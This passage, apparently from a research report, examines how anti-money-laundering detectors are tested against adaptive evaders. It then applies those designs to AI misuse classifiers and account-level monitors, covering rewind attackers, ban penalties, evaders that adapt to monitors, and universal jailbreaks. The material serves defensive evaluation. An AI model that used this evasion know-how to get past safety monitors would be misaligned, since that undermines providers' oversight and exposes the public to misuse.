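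In a second version, the evader may redirect anyone's payments to any account. Redirecting 10% of them lowered the same measure by 39–70%. This larger fall isn't directly comparable with the first version's, because the 10% is a share of all payments, not just laundering payments. On the small dataset with more laundering, 10% of all payments is about 86,000, most of them between honest customers, while half of the laundering payments in the test period is about 800. Random changes alone lowered the measure by 19–64%. No launderer could redirect other people's payments like this, and Heijmans and colleagues include this version partly to show why the limits on the evader are necessary.

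Even the limited evader has more freedom than a real launderer would have. It coordinates all 6,357 accounts involved in laundering in that dataset, though in AMLworld these belong to many separate criminals. The experiment also doesn't check whether the money still reaches its destination. Suppose A sends B 900 kronor and B passes 810 of it to F. If the program redirects A's payment to another account, B still pays F 810 kronor that it never received. A stricter test would recalculate every later payment and count the evasion as a success only if the money reached its destination.

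The table compares the five designs on the four conditions.

| Test | What the evader knows | Attempts | Limit on changes | Must the crime succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Östman and colleagues | Nothing | None | One switch, set in advance | Schemes follow complete patterns |
| Chen and colleagues | The detector's overall score after each edit | Several sequences per scheme | A budget for edits | No, apart from basic checks |
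| Korolev | What it learned in simulated practice | Many, during training | Refusals by the simulated economy | Each type pursues a goal |
| Ni and colleagues | Frozen accounts and the implied threshold | Two days | An explicit cost | Laundered value counts in its favour |
| Heijmans and colleagues | The detector, the network and all labels | A long search, then the best of 50 versions | A share of laundering payments | No check that money arrives |

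A tester can run the same evader with no feedback, then with account closures as the only feedback, and then with full access to the detector. Comparing the runs would show how much each kind of information helps an offender. Full access is the worst case. If the detector still catches the evader then, the weaker cases matter less, provided the evader can make every kind of change a real offender could.

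How long a rational evader keeps trying depends on how much they lose each time they fail. If an attempt has a 5% chance of success, another attempt is worthwhile only if the gain from success is more than 19 times the loss from failure. An evader who loses an established bank account each time might give up quickly, while one who loses nothing would keep trying indefinitely.

Evaders can also go elsewhere. In Ni and colleagues' model, launderers send some of their money through banks outside an information-sharing group. If sharing raises the chance of detection by 0.4 and the detour costs 0.1 in the same units, the share sent outside is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. If the detour costs 0.4, the share is 50%. A test that covered only the group's banks would count these launderers as deterred.

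The tester must also decide whether to retrain the detector on evasion. Heijmans and colleagues retrained theirs on networks in which the evader had redirected a fifth of the laundering payments. Even when a new attack redirected half the payments, the retrained detector's performance fell only about as much as the original's had under random changes. Without an attack, retraining changed performance by at most 1.3 percentage points. But the new attack was the same kind as the one used in training, so an evader who changed payment amounts or times might still have succeeded. The researchers suggest testing this next.

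### The same conditions for AI misuse classifiers

Tests of AI misuse classifiers already include adaptive attackers, and the four conditions apply to them without reference to particular attack methods. Anthropic's rewind-attacker, for example, is limited to 400 calls and succeeds only if it reaches its goal. The requirement to reach the goal is stricter than in most of the AML experiments. It matters more for conversations than for payments, because a simulated offender can always avoid detection by asking for something harmless.

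The weak point is the cost of failure. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past a classifier, and attempts are independent.

| Rule | Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 400 | 98% |
| Ban after 10 blocked attempts, five accounts | 50 | 39% |
| Ban after 10 blocked attempts, one account | 10 | 10% |

Every row uses the same classifier. An evader who learns from each block would succeed more often than these figures show, and one who can easily replace banned accounts would have a success rate closer to that in the first row. A published success rate is hard to interpret unless the developer also states the number of attempts and what happened after a block.

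Rewinding complicates tests of account-level monitors. When the automated attacker returns to an earlier point in a conversation, it no longer sees the failed branch. A real user can also start a new conversation, but the provider may still have the old one. The test should therefore give the monitor every abandoned branch, since a series of blocked requests may be the best evidence against the account.

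AI users also get two kinds of feedback. A refusal comes at once and concerns one request, while a ban may come weeks later and doesn't reveal which requests led to it. The AML designs mostly model one or the other. The score after every edit in TransXion is more like a refusal, and the frozen accounts in Ni and colleagues' game are more like a ban. In an AI provider's simulation, each offender should receive both. It might then learn very quickly how to phrase a request but learn very little about how to avoid a ban.

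### Whether to publish the simulator

Real offenders could learn to evade detection from a program that simulates successful evasion. Altman and colleagues withheld AMLworld's code for this reason, and they argue that a fixed dataset is much harder for launderers to exploit than the code.

Östman and colleagues published AMLGentex in full. They argue that its laundering patterns come from existing literature and that offenders can't copy a bank's detector, thresholds or labelling practices. They also think the simulation is too unlike real banking to help offenders much in practice. They add that later releases may have to be limited to trusted partners as synthetic data becomes more realistic.

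Withholding AMLworld's code has given it only limited protection. Chen et al. and Heijmans et al. each built evaders using only the public data, and each published their own code. Withholding the code has also hindered research, because outsiders can't vary the conditions or find out how AMLworld's creators tuned the released datasets.

The case for openness relies partly on banks keeping their detectors secret, but in the TransXion experiment, tactics practised against one kind of detector also worked well against another. However, both detectors worked on the same simulated network, whereas a bank trains its detector on its own customers' data. Someone who practised on AMLGentex would still have to guess which lessons carry over, and each wrong guess could get an account closed or lead to an arrest. For now, the risk from publishing a generic payment simulator seems small.

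A simulator's settings are more sensitive than its code. A bank can fit AMLGentex to its own records, and the fitted values would describe how normal customers look to that bank, which a launderer would want to imitate. The bank can use the public code and keep those values private. Korolev similarly makes the simulator's code public but keeps the trained evaders, the activity they generated and the configuration private.

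The trade-off in publishing a simulator is somewhat different for AI misuse. A fan-in is a well-known laundering pattern, but a realistic script for a biological weapons project could be dangerous even if nobody ran the simulator. An evader trained to get past a real classifier would be a working attack tool. Offenders can already practise against a chatbot's refusals by using the chatbot, so they would learn little about refusals from a simulator. They could learn much more about account-level monitors, whose decisions they see only when they lose an account. A provider could publish the test rules, the program that generates ordinary users and the overall results, and give the scripts and trained evaders only to vetted testers.

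## Whether results on synthetic data hold for real data

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the offenders in a simulator. Before relying on that figure, a bank or AI provider has to know which of three claims the simulator can support:

- **Resemblance:** the simulated activity looks like real activity.
- **Ranking:** the detector that does best in the simulator would also do best on real data.
- **Prediction:** the scores themselves, such as the 80%, would be about the same on real data.

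One of these claims can be true when another is false. A simulator might copy the size and timing of real payments perfectly and still contain launderers who behave unlike any real criminal. Tests on a crude simulator might rank detectors correctly just because good detectors do well on almost any data. Prediction would be the most useful of the three but is the hardest to check, because nobody knows what share of real offenders a monitor catches.

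### Matching known statistics

Altman and colleagues compared their large AMLworld dataset with the lower laundering rate to a study of 180 million real transactions at a major Italian bank. That study searched for two suspicious patterns, scatter-gather and gather-scatter, and found 855 instances in six months. Altman and colleagues calculate that about 1 in 21,000 of the bank's transactions belonged to one of these patterns, compared with 1 in 21,440 in the AMLworld dataset.

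The evidence probably doesn't justify so close a match. The bank's figure implies about ten transactions per pattern, but the only reported limit is that each pattern had fewer than 20 accounts. A scatter-gather with 12 accounts has 20 transactions, and if that were typical, the bank's rate would be about 1 in 10,500. The two patterns make up only 8,212 of the roughly 100,000 laundering transactions in the AMLworld dataset, so the comparison doesn't cover the other 92%. The Italian study found payments with a suspicious shape, which is not the same as confirmed laundering.

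AMLworld also roughly matches US Federal Reserve figures on the number of transactions per account and the mix of payment methods. Altman and colleagues adjust the simulator's settings when such totals look wrong, which may explain some of this agreement.

Chen and colleagues compared the shape of TransXion's network with published findings about payment systems. They calculated each statistic for each day and averaged the results.

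| Daily average | TransXion | AMLSim | AMLworld | SAML-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accounts in the largest connected group | 89% | 84% | 38% | 0.1% |
| Assortativity (negative if busy accounts deal mostly with quiet ones) | −0.49 | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.12 |
| Transitivity (how often two partners of one account also deal with each other) | 0.0021 | 0.0012 | 0.0007 | 0.0000 |

Real payment networks tend to have one large connected group, a few busy hubs and little clustering, and TransXion has all three. But Chen and colleagues give no target values from a real bank, so it is unclear what result would have counted as a failure. Also, much of the research they cite concerns payments between banks, whereas TransXion's accounts belong to people and shops.

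The statistics don't determine how hard the laundering is to find either. AMLSim is close to TransXion on the first measure, and its transitivity is of the same order of magnitude, yet Multi-GIN's average precision (AP) on TransXion was less than half its AP on AMLSim. This isn't surprising, because laundering is so rare that any statistic for the whole network mostly describes honest customers. If a simulator's data resembles real data on these statistics, that is some reason to trust the false positive rate measured on it, but almost no reason to trust the recall.

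### Testing SynthAML against the bank's own alerts

Jensen and colleagues had the real Spar Nord alerts from which they made SynthAML, so they could check more than whether the synthetic data resembled the real data. They trained six models on alerts from 2020 to predict whether the bank would report an alert to the authorities, and tested them on alerts from 2021. They did this with only synthetic alerts, with only real alerts, and with synthetic alerts for training and real ones for testing. The table gives each model's AUC.

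| Model | Synthetic training, synthetic test | Synthetic training, real test | Real training, real test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.641 | 0.645 | 0.748 |
| LightGBM | 0.637 | 0.631 | 0.756 |
| Random forest | 0.626 | 0.589 | 0.750 |
| Neural network | 0.573 | 0.584 | 0.665 |
| Support vector machine | 0.563 | 0.549 | 0.676 |
| Decision tree | 0.520 | 0.523 | 0.564 |

The models trained on synthetic data rank in the same order on both tests. Jensen and colleagues take this as a sign that performance on SynthAML carries over to real data. The order of the neural network and the random forest is uncertain, though, because the neural network's score on real alerts varied by several points between runs.

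A bank would normally train its detector on its own records, so the more relevant comparison is between the outer columns. The synthetic data did quite well for choosing a model. Of the 15 pairs of models, 12 are in the same order in both columns, and a bank that chose logistic regression because it did best on SynthAML would have lost only 0.008 of AUC compared with LightGBM.

The synthetic data poorly predicted the models' scores on real data. Every model scored between 0.04 and 0.12 lower on synthetic data, and the best AUC was 0.64 there, compared with about 0.76 on real data. The synthetic alerts evidently lost much of the information that separates reported alerts from dismissed ones. The synthetic data understated the detectors' performance in this case, but another synthetic dataset could overstate it.

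Two features of the design made the test easier to pass. First, Jensen and colleagues built SynthAML from the alerts of both years, so the synthetic training data contained some information about the real alerts in the test, as they acknowledge. Second, they adjusted the synthetic payments so that the average size and variance roughly matched the real ones for each payment type, direction and outcome, with some noise in the outcomes. The models' inputs included those same averages and spreads.

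SynthAML's ranking of models held up on real data even though the two datasets differ. SynthAML has too many cash payments and too few incoming transfers, and its alerts cluster around the turn of the year in a smooth curve that the real alerts don't follow. A tester who looked only at these differences might have rejected a dataset that is useful for comparing models.

Because the labels are the bank's own decisions, the experiment can't show whether SynthAML would rank detectors correctly on laundering that the bank missed.

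### Moving between two versions of one simulator

AMLworld allows a weaker test, which is whether a detector still works when the simulator's settings change. A detector that fails this test is unlikely to work at a real bank. In the experiments by Altman and colleagues, the decision-tree methods performed as inconsistently as the graph neural network PNA when trained on data with a higher laundering rate and tested on data with a lower one. The table gives their F1 scores.

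| Lower-rate test set | LightGBM, trained on lower-rate data | LightGBM, trained on higher-rate data | XGBoost, trained on lower-rate data | XGBoost, trained on higher-rate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 21% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Medium | 21% | 33% | 28% | 30% |
| Large | 17% | 22% | 24% | 17% |

The higher-rate data contains more examples of laundering, which probably explains the improvements. The zeros may reflect the alert threshold more than what the detectors learned. F1 depends on the threshold, and a threshold that works well for one laundering rate can work very badly for another. AUC or AP would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

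The methods' ranking was steadier when each detector was trained and tested on the same version. On the two medium datasets, all five methods ranked in the same order, although their scores fell from 42–66% to 4–28%. On the small datasets, only two neighbouring methods swapped places. On the large ones, however, LightGBM and XGBoost swapped places, and XGBoost's score varied greatly between runs.

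For an AI provider, this suggests using a simulator to choose a type of monitor, then training that monitor on real records where possible. Deploying a monitor trained only on simulated users would be riskier.

### Difficulty as a setting

Real laundering is hard to find, so a low score on synthetic data can look like a sign of realism. Östman and colleagues used this idea in designing AMLGentex. They had no real laundering data to copy, so they tuned the synthetic data with the aim of making 98% of a decision tree's alerts false. That figure was the top of the range they took from the consultancies PwC (in 2010) and McKinsey (in 2020). They also aimed to make the tree rely about equally on all its inputs, so that no single input would give launderers away. From the settings with the best trade-offs between these two goals, they chose the one closest to the 98% target.

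This makes part of the result circular. If someone tests a decision tree on the dataset and finds that it performs as badly as a bank's system, they have recovered the number the optimiser was set to match. The dataset can't be evidence that laundering is hard to detect, or that banks' systems are as poor as the consultancies reported.

Matching the target doesn't show that the simulated launderers behave realistically either. A decision tree's alerts can be 98% false because launderers are very rare or because they are very well hidden. Launderers are fairly common in the released dataset, so they have to be well hidden to produce that rate, but a real bank's false alerts may have a different cause.

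The tuning may also have influenced which models do well. The decision tree used each account's own features and ignored the links between accounts, so the tuning favoured weakening the clues in those features more than the clues in the links. Two graph neural networks did best in Östman and colleagues' experiments. They might have done best anyway, but a tester should repeat the comparison on data tuned against a graph model before attributing the whole advantage to the models.

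Other results depend less on the target. Östman and colleagues can still measure how much worse a detector becomes when labels disappear, because both versions of the test are equally difficult to begin with. A bank can also fit the simulator to its own records instead of the published figure, but the measures suggested for this, such as the number of links per account and the average payment, again mostly describe honest customers. A better check would be to tune the simulator on one detector's real results and see whether it correctly predicts how a different detector performs.

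Chen and colleagues also treat low detection scores as a sign of "increased difficulty and realism". Some of the low scores on TransXion may instead come from poor training. XGBoost and LightGBM build similar models from the same information, but XGBoost had an AUC of 0.79 on TransXion and LightGBM only 0.41. On AMLSim, XGBoost was almost perfect at 0.99, while LightGBM did no better than guessing at 0.49, so LightGBM was probably badly trained. In Altman and colleagues' experiments, the two methods scored within half a percentage point of each other on the small higher-rate dataset.

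This affects another of Chen and colleagues' findings. When they gave the models information about each customer, such as demographic details, AUC on TransXion rose by 0.295 for LightGBM and 0.085 for XGBoost. They attribute the gains to TransXion's rich customer profiles, but part of LightGBM's larger gain could come from fixing whatever had gone wrong in training, so XGBoost's gain is the safer estimate of how much the profiles help.

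How hard a dataset is also depends on the detector. By F1, XGBoost did worse on SAML-D (0.19) than on TransXion (0.24), even though graph neural networks detect SAML-D's laundering almost perfectly. TransXion seems to be harder for graph networks, because all five that Chen and colleagues tested had their lowest AP on it. It is still unclear whether TransXion is hard in the same way that real laundering is.

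### Replaying real events

Another approach is to run a detector on the records of crimes that have since become public. Korolev did this for 68 of the 266 events in a registry. The 68 took place on the Ethereum and Tron blockchains and included sanctions, hacks and thefts from exchanges. Korolev used rules fixed before scoring to exclude events without a listed address, events on networks the detector doesn't cover, and 110 events on Bitcoin.

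Each event has between one and nine addresses, and Korolev counted it as detected if the detector flagged at least one of them at an alert rate of 0.1%. If the detector flagged addresses at random, it would detect an event with m addresses with probability

1 − (1 − 0.001)^m

For an event with four addresses, this is about 0.4%. Over all 68 events, random flagging would detect 0.26 events on average, while the detector flagged addresses in 40.

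That is strong evidence that the scores contain information about real crime, but weaker evidence about how many crimes the detector would catch in time. The scores use each address's complete history, including anything that happened after the crime or after the authorities named the address. The flagged addresses on Ethereum first appeared a median of 529 days before publication, and those on Tron 648 days, but Korolev warns against reading this as early warning. Measuring early warning would require deleting all data after a given date, recalculating the features and scoring the addresses again, which Korolev has not yet done.

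The 68 events may not be independent either. Thirteen of the 40 detections fall into two batches, six on Ethereum and seven on Tron. Within each batch, every event has one flagged address and the same publication date, number of addresses and lead time. If the detections in each batch all come from the same flagged address, the result is closer to 29 detections in 57 events, or 51% instead of 59%. The median lead on Tron would fall from 648 days to about 502.

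Korolev describes the events as external to the detector's training labels. But those labels come partly from public sanctions lists, and many of the events are sanctions. If the same address appears in both, the detector may have learned the answer in training. A list of the overlapping addresses, or a replay without them, would settle this.

A replay also can't measure false alerts, because the registry doesn't show which of the other flagged addresses are innocent. The registry leaves out crimes that nobody discovered, so the detection rate applies only to the kind of crime that becomes public.

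Even so, the replay's results differ greatly from those of Korolev's simulation, in which the same detector barely distinguished trained evaders from ordinary addresses. A tester with only the simulation would have concluded that the detector was nearly useless.

An AI provider that keeps dated logs could run a stricter replay. For each confirmed misuse campaign, it could give the monitor only the first day of the account's history, then the first two days, and so on, and record when the monitor first raises an alert. It would have to leave out any campaign whose conversations it had used to train the monitor, and report separately on campaigns that the monitor had originally detected.

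### Synthetic prompts and real ones

The question of whether results on SynthAML hold for real data also applies to tests of AI misuse classifiers, since developers often train and test them on prompts that a language model wrote. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) shows how misleading a test can be when its prompts come from the same sources as the training data. One classifier of malicious prompts had an AUC of 0.997 on new prompts from datasets it had trained on. When the researchers kept a whole dataset out of training and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. The chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one therefore rose about 30-fold, from 0.3% to 8.8%.

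The classifier had apparently learned features specific to each dataset as well as signs of malice. If every prompt in a dataset were malicious, it could do well just by recognising the dataset. But the gap also appeared in datasets that mixed malicious and harmless prompts, so all-malicious datasets can't fully explain it. A developer who generates 10,000 prompts, trains on 8,000 and tests on the rest is running the easier test, because the training and test prompts come from the same dataset.

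*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares guard models, which are language models trained to classify unsafe text, on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 new ones. It attributes the gap in performance between the two sets to wording. The public prompts are openly harmful, while the new ones place the request in a context the model has to interpret. Guard models may also have seen some of the public prompts in training.

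*NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared synthetic prompts with human-written ones more directly. It tested three guard models on prompts about self-harm and medical advice from three sources: people, a language model with simple instructions, and the paper's own method, which builds prompts from detailed lists of topics and published research. The table gives the share of prompts that each guard model classified as safe.

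| Subject | Guard model | Human-written | Simple synthetic | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | A | 29.6% | 35.6% | 73.0% |
| Self-harm | B | 13.7% | 11.3% | 56.4% |
| Self-harm | C | 40.3% | 2.0% | 47.1% |
| Medical advice | A | 67.1% | 1.7% | 78.8% |
| Medical advice | B | 60.3% | 68.4% | 81.4% |
| Medical advice | C | 32.2% | 29.2% | 50.2% |

On both subjects, the guard model that missed the fewest simple synthetic prompts missed the most human-written ones. A developer who relied on the simple prompts would therefore have picked model C for self-harm and model A for medical advice. These mistakes would matter much more than SynthAML's ranking errors, which made little difference.

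The instructions may explain some of this. For medical advice, Rashid and colleagues told the language model to make every prompt include an attempt to get round the safeguards, so Model A may have detected those attempts rather than the medical questions. Classifying a medical question as safe may also not be an error, because the guard models have no category for medical advice. The self-harm results are therefore more informative.

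The human-written prompts aren't a sample of real chatbot traffic either. The medical advice prompts come from published test sets, and the self-harm prompts come from research on detecting suicidal thoughts in social media posts. Rashid and colleagues also judge a set of prompts by how many failures it produces. Their own set produces the most, but as with TransXion, a harder test isn't necessarily more realistic.

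Synthetic prompts can also differ from real ones in ways unrelated to harm. In the instructions for the second of *Fence*'s two language models, each pair consists of safe real text and harmful synthetic text. The instructions list signs of synthetic text, such as a lack of technical detail, unnatural coherence and contrived realism. A classifier trained on such pairs could partly learn to tell machine-written text from human text. It would then score well on synthetic tests and miss a real offender who writes naturally. The same risk arises if an AI provider mixes simulated offenders with real users. The provider could check for this by adding harmless synthetic users and seeing whether the monitor flags them more often than real ones.

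### Blind spots in common

If similar language models generated a classifier's training data and its test data, both sets lack any harmful request that neither model would produce. If the classifier cannot recognise such a request, its test score is unaffected.

Research on medical images suggests that generated examples can also be too simple. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) used several image generators to expand a set of 362 photographs of staged injuries. Many of the generated images looked plausible but showed cleaner, more typical injuries, which made them easier to classify than the photographs. None of the generators consistently improved a classifier more than ordinary image distortions did. Text may behave differently, but a provider with a few confirmed cases of biological misuse would also have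 little real data to generate examples from.

A developer could measure shared blind spots by having two unrelated language models, X and Y, write requests for the same list of harmful projects, then training one classifier on each model's text and testing both classifiers on both sets of requests. Suppose the classifier trained on X's text catches 95% of X's requests and 80% of Y's, while the classifier trained on Y's text catches 95% of Y's and 80% of X's. The two sets are equally hard, so the 15-point gap must come from each classifier's familiarity with the writing of the model it was trained on. A third set written by experts would also be useful, because two language models can share blind spots even if different companies made them.

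None of these studies compares a classifier's recall on simulated offenders with its recall on confirmed ones. The nearest work, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), examines a different kind of failure. It uses about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from four deployments to test forecasts of how often new models would misbehave after release. The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the outcomes. They included only conversations without attached files, from users who allow their data to be used for improving models.

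A provider could test a misuse monitor in the same order, using a simulator to predict what share of accounts the monitor will flag and what share of those reviewers will confirm, writing the predictions down, and then running the monitor on real traffic. A large error in the predicted flag rate would show that the simulated ordinary users are unrealistic, but an accurate prediction would be much weaker evidence about the simulated offenders. If a million accounts include 100 offenders and the monitor raises about 1,000 false alerts, catching 90 offenders would bring the total to about 1,090 alerts, and catching 50 would bring it to about 1,050. Random variation in the false alerts could easily hide that difference.

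## A simulator for AI misuse monitors, worked through

An AI provider could combine the AML designs into one test of an account-level monitor. The protocol below illustrates this with invented numbers. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, on payments or on AI systems, but nobody has shown that the whole test would predict how many real offenders a monitor catches.

### The protocol

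Here a campaign means one harmful project, which may use several accounts.

| Step | What the tester puts in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define users and campaigns | Jobs, interests and habits; the share of experts; each campaign's goal, steps and accounts | A list of accounts with the true offenders marked |
| 2. Generate histories | The list, and the provider's AI model with its usual safeguards | Dated requests and answers, and a record of the steps each campaign completed |
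| 3. Restrict the view | What the provider stores, for how long, and which accounts it can link | The log the monitor receives, with features recalculated from it |
| 4. Corrupt the training labels | Shares of missing and wrong labels, and delays | Labels for training, with the true ones in a separate file |
| 5. Fix the alert budget | The number of accounts reviewers can examine | The highest-scoring accounts, up to that number |
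| 6. Let evaders respond | The number of rounds, what evaders learn, and the cost of losing an account | New histories and a new list of alerts for each round |
| 7. Score against the truth | The alerts and the true labels | Precision, recall for accounts and campaigns, time of first alert, campaigns completed |
| 8. Vary one setting | A new value for one input | The difference it makes |

The tester should generate two populations, one to train the monitor and one to score it. They should keep all of a campaign's accounts in the same population, as AMLGentex can do with laundering schemes.

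The alert budget should be close to the provider's real one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* lets monitors flag up to 10% of harmless records, which is fine for comparing monitors but would mean about 100,000 false alerts among a million accounts. Its main results also choose the best threshold using the same records that are being scored. When the researchers set the threshold on separate records, the share of split harmful tasks that one model flagged at the right time fell by about 12 percentage points on average. Reviewing the 1,000 highest-scoring accounts avoids this problem, because the cutoff doesn't depend on the true labels.

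Step 6 needs a realistic time penalty for getting caught. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring this penalty separately, because red teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer bans nobody, but tells red teamers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their totals. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the provider's identity checks. A simulator could apply the same penalty to its evaders. If a new account takes six hours to open, an evader who would have lost ten accounts has 60 hours added to its total.

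The tester also has to decide whether the provider can retrain the monitor between rounds. If each round lasts a month and labels take three months to arrive, three rounds of adaptation will pass before labels from any of them are available for retraining.

### A million accounts and 100 campaigns

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and 400 of them belong to 100 campaigns with four accounts each. Reviewers can examine 1,000 accounts and recognise every offender among them. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor flags at least one of its accounts.

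In the first round, the monitor flags half of the offending accounts. If detections are independent, the chance that all four accounts in a campaign escape is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so the monitor catches about 94% of campaigns. The evaders then adapt, and the monitor flags only 10% of their accounts. The chance that all four escape rises to 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

| | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
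|---|---|---|
| Offending accounts among the 1,000 alerts | 200 | 40 |
| Innocent accounts among the 1,000 alerts | 800 | 960 |
| Precision | 20% | 4% |
| Recall per account | 50% | 10% |
| Campaigns caught, if detections are independent | 94% | 34% |
| False positive rate | 0.080% | 0.096% |

The false positive rate hardly changes, so a developer who reported only that number would barely notice that the monitor had lost four fifths of its recall. Even after adaptation, the alerts' 4% precision is 100 times that of a random sample, in which one account in 2,500 would belong to an offender. Whether that is worth the reviewers' time depends on how much harm the campaigns could do.

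These percentages are averages. In a single run with 100 campaigns, the 95% intervals for the campaign figures would be roughly 87–98% around 94% and 25–44% around 34%. Ten runs with new campaigns would narrow the intervals to about ±1.5 and ±3 percentage points, respectively.

### When the four accounts evade together

Detections in a campaign are unlikely to be independent, because one person may write all the requests, in the same style and with the same jailbreak.

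| How detections within a campaign are related | Campaigns caught at 50% recall per account | Campaigns caught at 10% recall per account |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 94% | 34% |
| Some campaigns hide much better than others | 67% | 26% |
| The monitor flags all four accounts or none | 50% | 10% |

For the middle row, at 50% recall, the monitor has a 90% chance of flagging each account in half the campaigns and a 10% chance in the other half. At 10% recall, the chance is 55% in a tenth of the campaigns and 5% in the rest. Precision and recall per account are the same in all three rows. A provider that knew only those two numbers couldn't tell whether it was missing 6 or 50 of every 100 campaigns.

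If reviewers can trace a campaign's other accounts from the first one they find, the number of accounts they stop also depends on whether the monitor tends to catch or miss accounts in the same campaign together. At 50% recall, they would stop about 375 of the 400 accounts if detections were independent, but only 200 if the monitor flagged either all four accounts in a campaign or none.

The tester should therefore count the caught campaigns directly instead of calculating the number from recall per account. The simulated accounts also need a realistic reason to be caught or missed together. If a language model writes each account's requests separately, in a different style, detections will be more independent than they are in practice, and the simulator will overstate how many campaigns the monitor catches.

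### Changing one setting at a time

In a sensible baseline, the monitor sees each account's full history and gets correct labels immediately, and offenders don't adapt. The tester then makes one of these conditions worse in each run and leaves the others unchanged. Using the same simulated people in every run keeps chance differences between populations from affecting the comparison.

This procedure can miss the effects of combining settings. If offenders never change their methods, a monitor with labels three months out of date has still been trained on every method it will face, so the delay looks harmless. Suppose late labels alone reduce recall from 50% to 48%, and adaptation alone reduces it to 30%. Adding the two losses would predict 28%, but together they might reduce recall to 10%, because the monitor never gets labels for the methods currently in use. Four settings with a good and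 a bad value each give only 16 combinations, so a provider could probably run them all.

### Simulators that already exist

Facebook built something similar for social media. *WES* (2020) describes a simulation called WW, in which bots play users on the platform's real software but are kept apart from real users. Some bots try to post prohibited content or find others trying to do the same. If they discover a violation that the platform doesn't detect, engineers can fix the gap before real users exploit it. The researchers were also developing programs to search for product changes that would hinder the bots. *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023) describes a later test in which a bot posts content to check whether the platform's systems automatically catch violations.

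An AI provider could likewise run its simulator on its real software, which would expose faults like the one in Anthropic's bounty trial, where some text got through after the classifier had flagged it. But posting a violation to see whether the system reacts doesn't show how many innocent users would end up in the review queue.

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) takes a different approach to testing whether language models can find employees who threaten their own company. A conventional program decides all the facts, such as who logged in and when, and language models write only the messages. This prevents contradictions, such as the same incident happening at 3 a.m. in a chat message and 9 a.m. in a ticket. The simulation covers 51 days and has three problem employees, each of whom behaves normally until a set day.

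Flynt tested ten models. Some had equally accurate final verdicts, but the number of false alarms they raised before those verdicts differed by a factor of about 100. In one attack, the attacker phones an employee and then logs in to that employee's account. The weaker models detected the attack but identified the victim as the attacker. A simulator of AI misuse should include hijacked accounts too, since banning the owner would be a mistake even if every flagged request was harmful. OrgForge-IT has only three offenders, though, so it is more useful as a design than for estimating recall. About 3.7% of its records are signs of a threat, whereas only 0.04% of accounts in the example above belong to offenders.

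Simulated offenders also need variety. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents different identities, interests and harmful strategies, then had them write harmful content. This content was harder for detectors to recognise than the content in existing benchmarks. As with TransXion, being harder to detect doesn't make it more realistic, but the method could keep 100 simulated campaigns from reading as if one person had written them all.

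Clymer and colleagues' simulation has no innocent users and estimates harm instead of recall. Their model starts from the time a novice needs for a harmful project. Suppose the project takes 100 requests and the novice makes ten a day. Without safeguards, it would take ten days. If getting round the safeguards adds 50 days, the project takes 60, and a novice willing to spend only a month won't finish. Averaging over how long different people would persist gives the chance that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying this by the number of attempts a year and the damage from each success gives the expected annual damage.

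Clymer and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. In their example, three months passed before the risk exceeded the developer's limit, so a developer who responded within one month would be in time. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, many from expert judgement. It also assumes that offenders make the same requests in the same order however strong the safeguards are, which the evaders in step 6 would not do. Still, a provider could use the model to turn its simulator's results into something closer to a measure of risk, by replacing the assumed 50 days with the time its simulated evaders needed.

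### Where laundering and AI misuse differ

The most serious difference is that conversations lack the fixed format of payments. A payment simulator can check by arithmetic that no account spends more than it has and that laundered money reaches its destination, but no similar calculation shows whether a conversation brought someone closer to a weapon. This weakens the design because the realism of the histories and the accuracy of the "true" labels both depend on the language model that writes the requests.

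Flynt's division of labour solves part of the problem. A program could decide that an offender works on the fourth step of a project on Tuesday, and a language model could phrase the request. The program has complete control over a clue in a company's records that may be as simple as a login at 2 a.m., but the harm in a conversation lies in the words. Language models don't reliably write harmful requests when told to, so someone has to check the text, and the checks aren't reliable either. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* had different AI models mark where the harm began in 40 records, and they chose exactly the same message in only 27. The protocol should work better for cyberattacks, where a program can test whether the attack succeeded, than for biology, where it usually can't.

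Another difference is that people who misuse AI can download a model that nobody monitors. Launderers can use cash for a while, but they generally need the financial system to spend large sums openly. The tester of an AI monitor should therefore count how many campaigns it would prevent, not just how many it catches. If 40 of the 100 campaigns could do everything with a downloaded model, a monitor that catches 94% of campaigns would prevent only about 56.

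Offenders may prefer a monitored service even if they have an equally capable model of their own. Brown and colleagues give the example of someone whose computer runs a model at a hundredth of the provider's speed. The provider may also offer tools that the offender lacks. A simulated offender should therefore compare the time saved with the risk of detection, and the tester should repeat the test whenever a better downloadable model comes out.

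Counting all campaigns equally would also be misleading, because one successful biological attack could do more harm than thousands of frauds. Suppose that, of 100 campaigns, 99 are frauds that each do one unit of harm and one is a weapons project that would do 10,000. A monitor that catches 94 frauds but misses the weapons project prevents less than 1% of the harm, while one that catches the weapons project and only 33 frauds prevents more than 99%.

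This changes the scoring, but weighting each campaign by its harm would make the result depend almost entirely on one simulated project. It would be better to generate a separate batch of severe campaigns and report recall for each kind. At least 59 severe campaigns would be needed to support a claim of 95% recall. The design is also weaker for projects that need very few requests. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their method, which gives the developer time to respond only if the offender needs days or weeks of help. An account-level monitor has the same problem, because an account with one harmful request has almost no history to examine.

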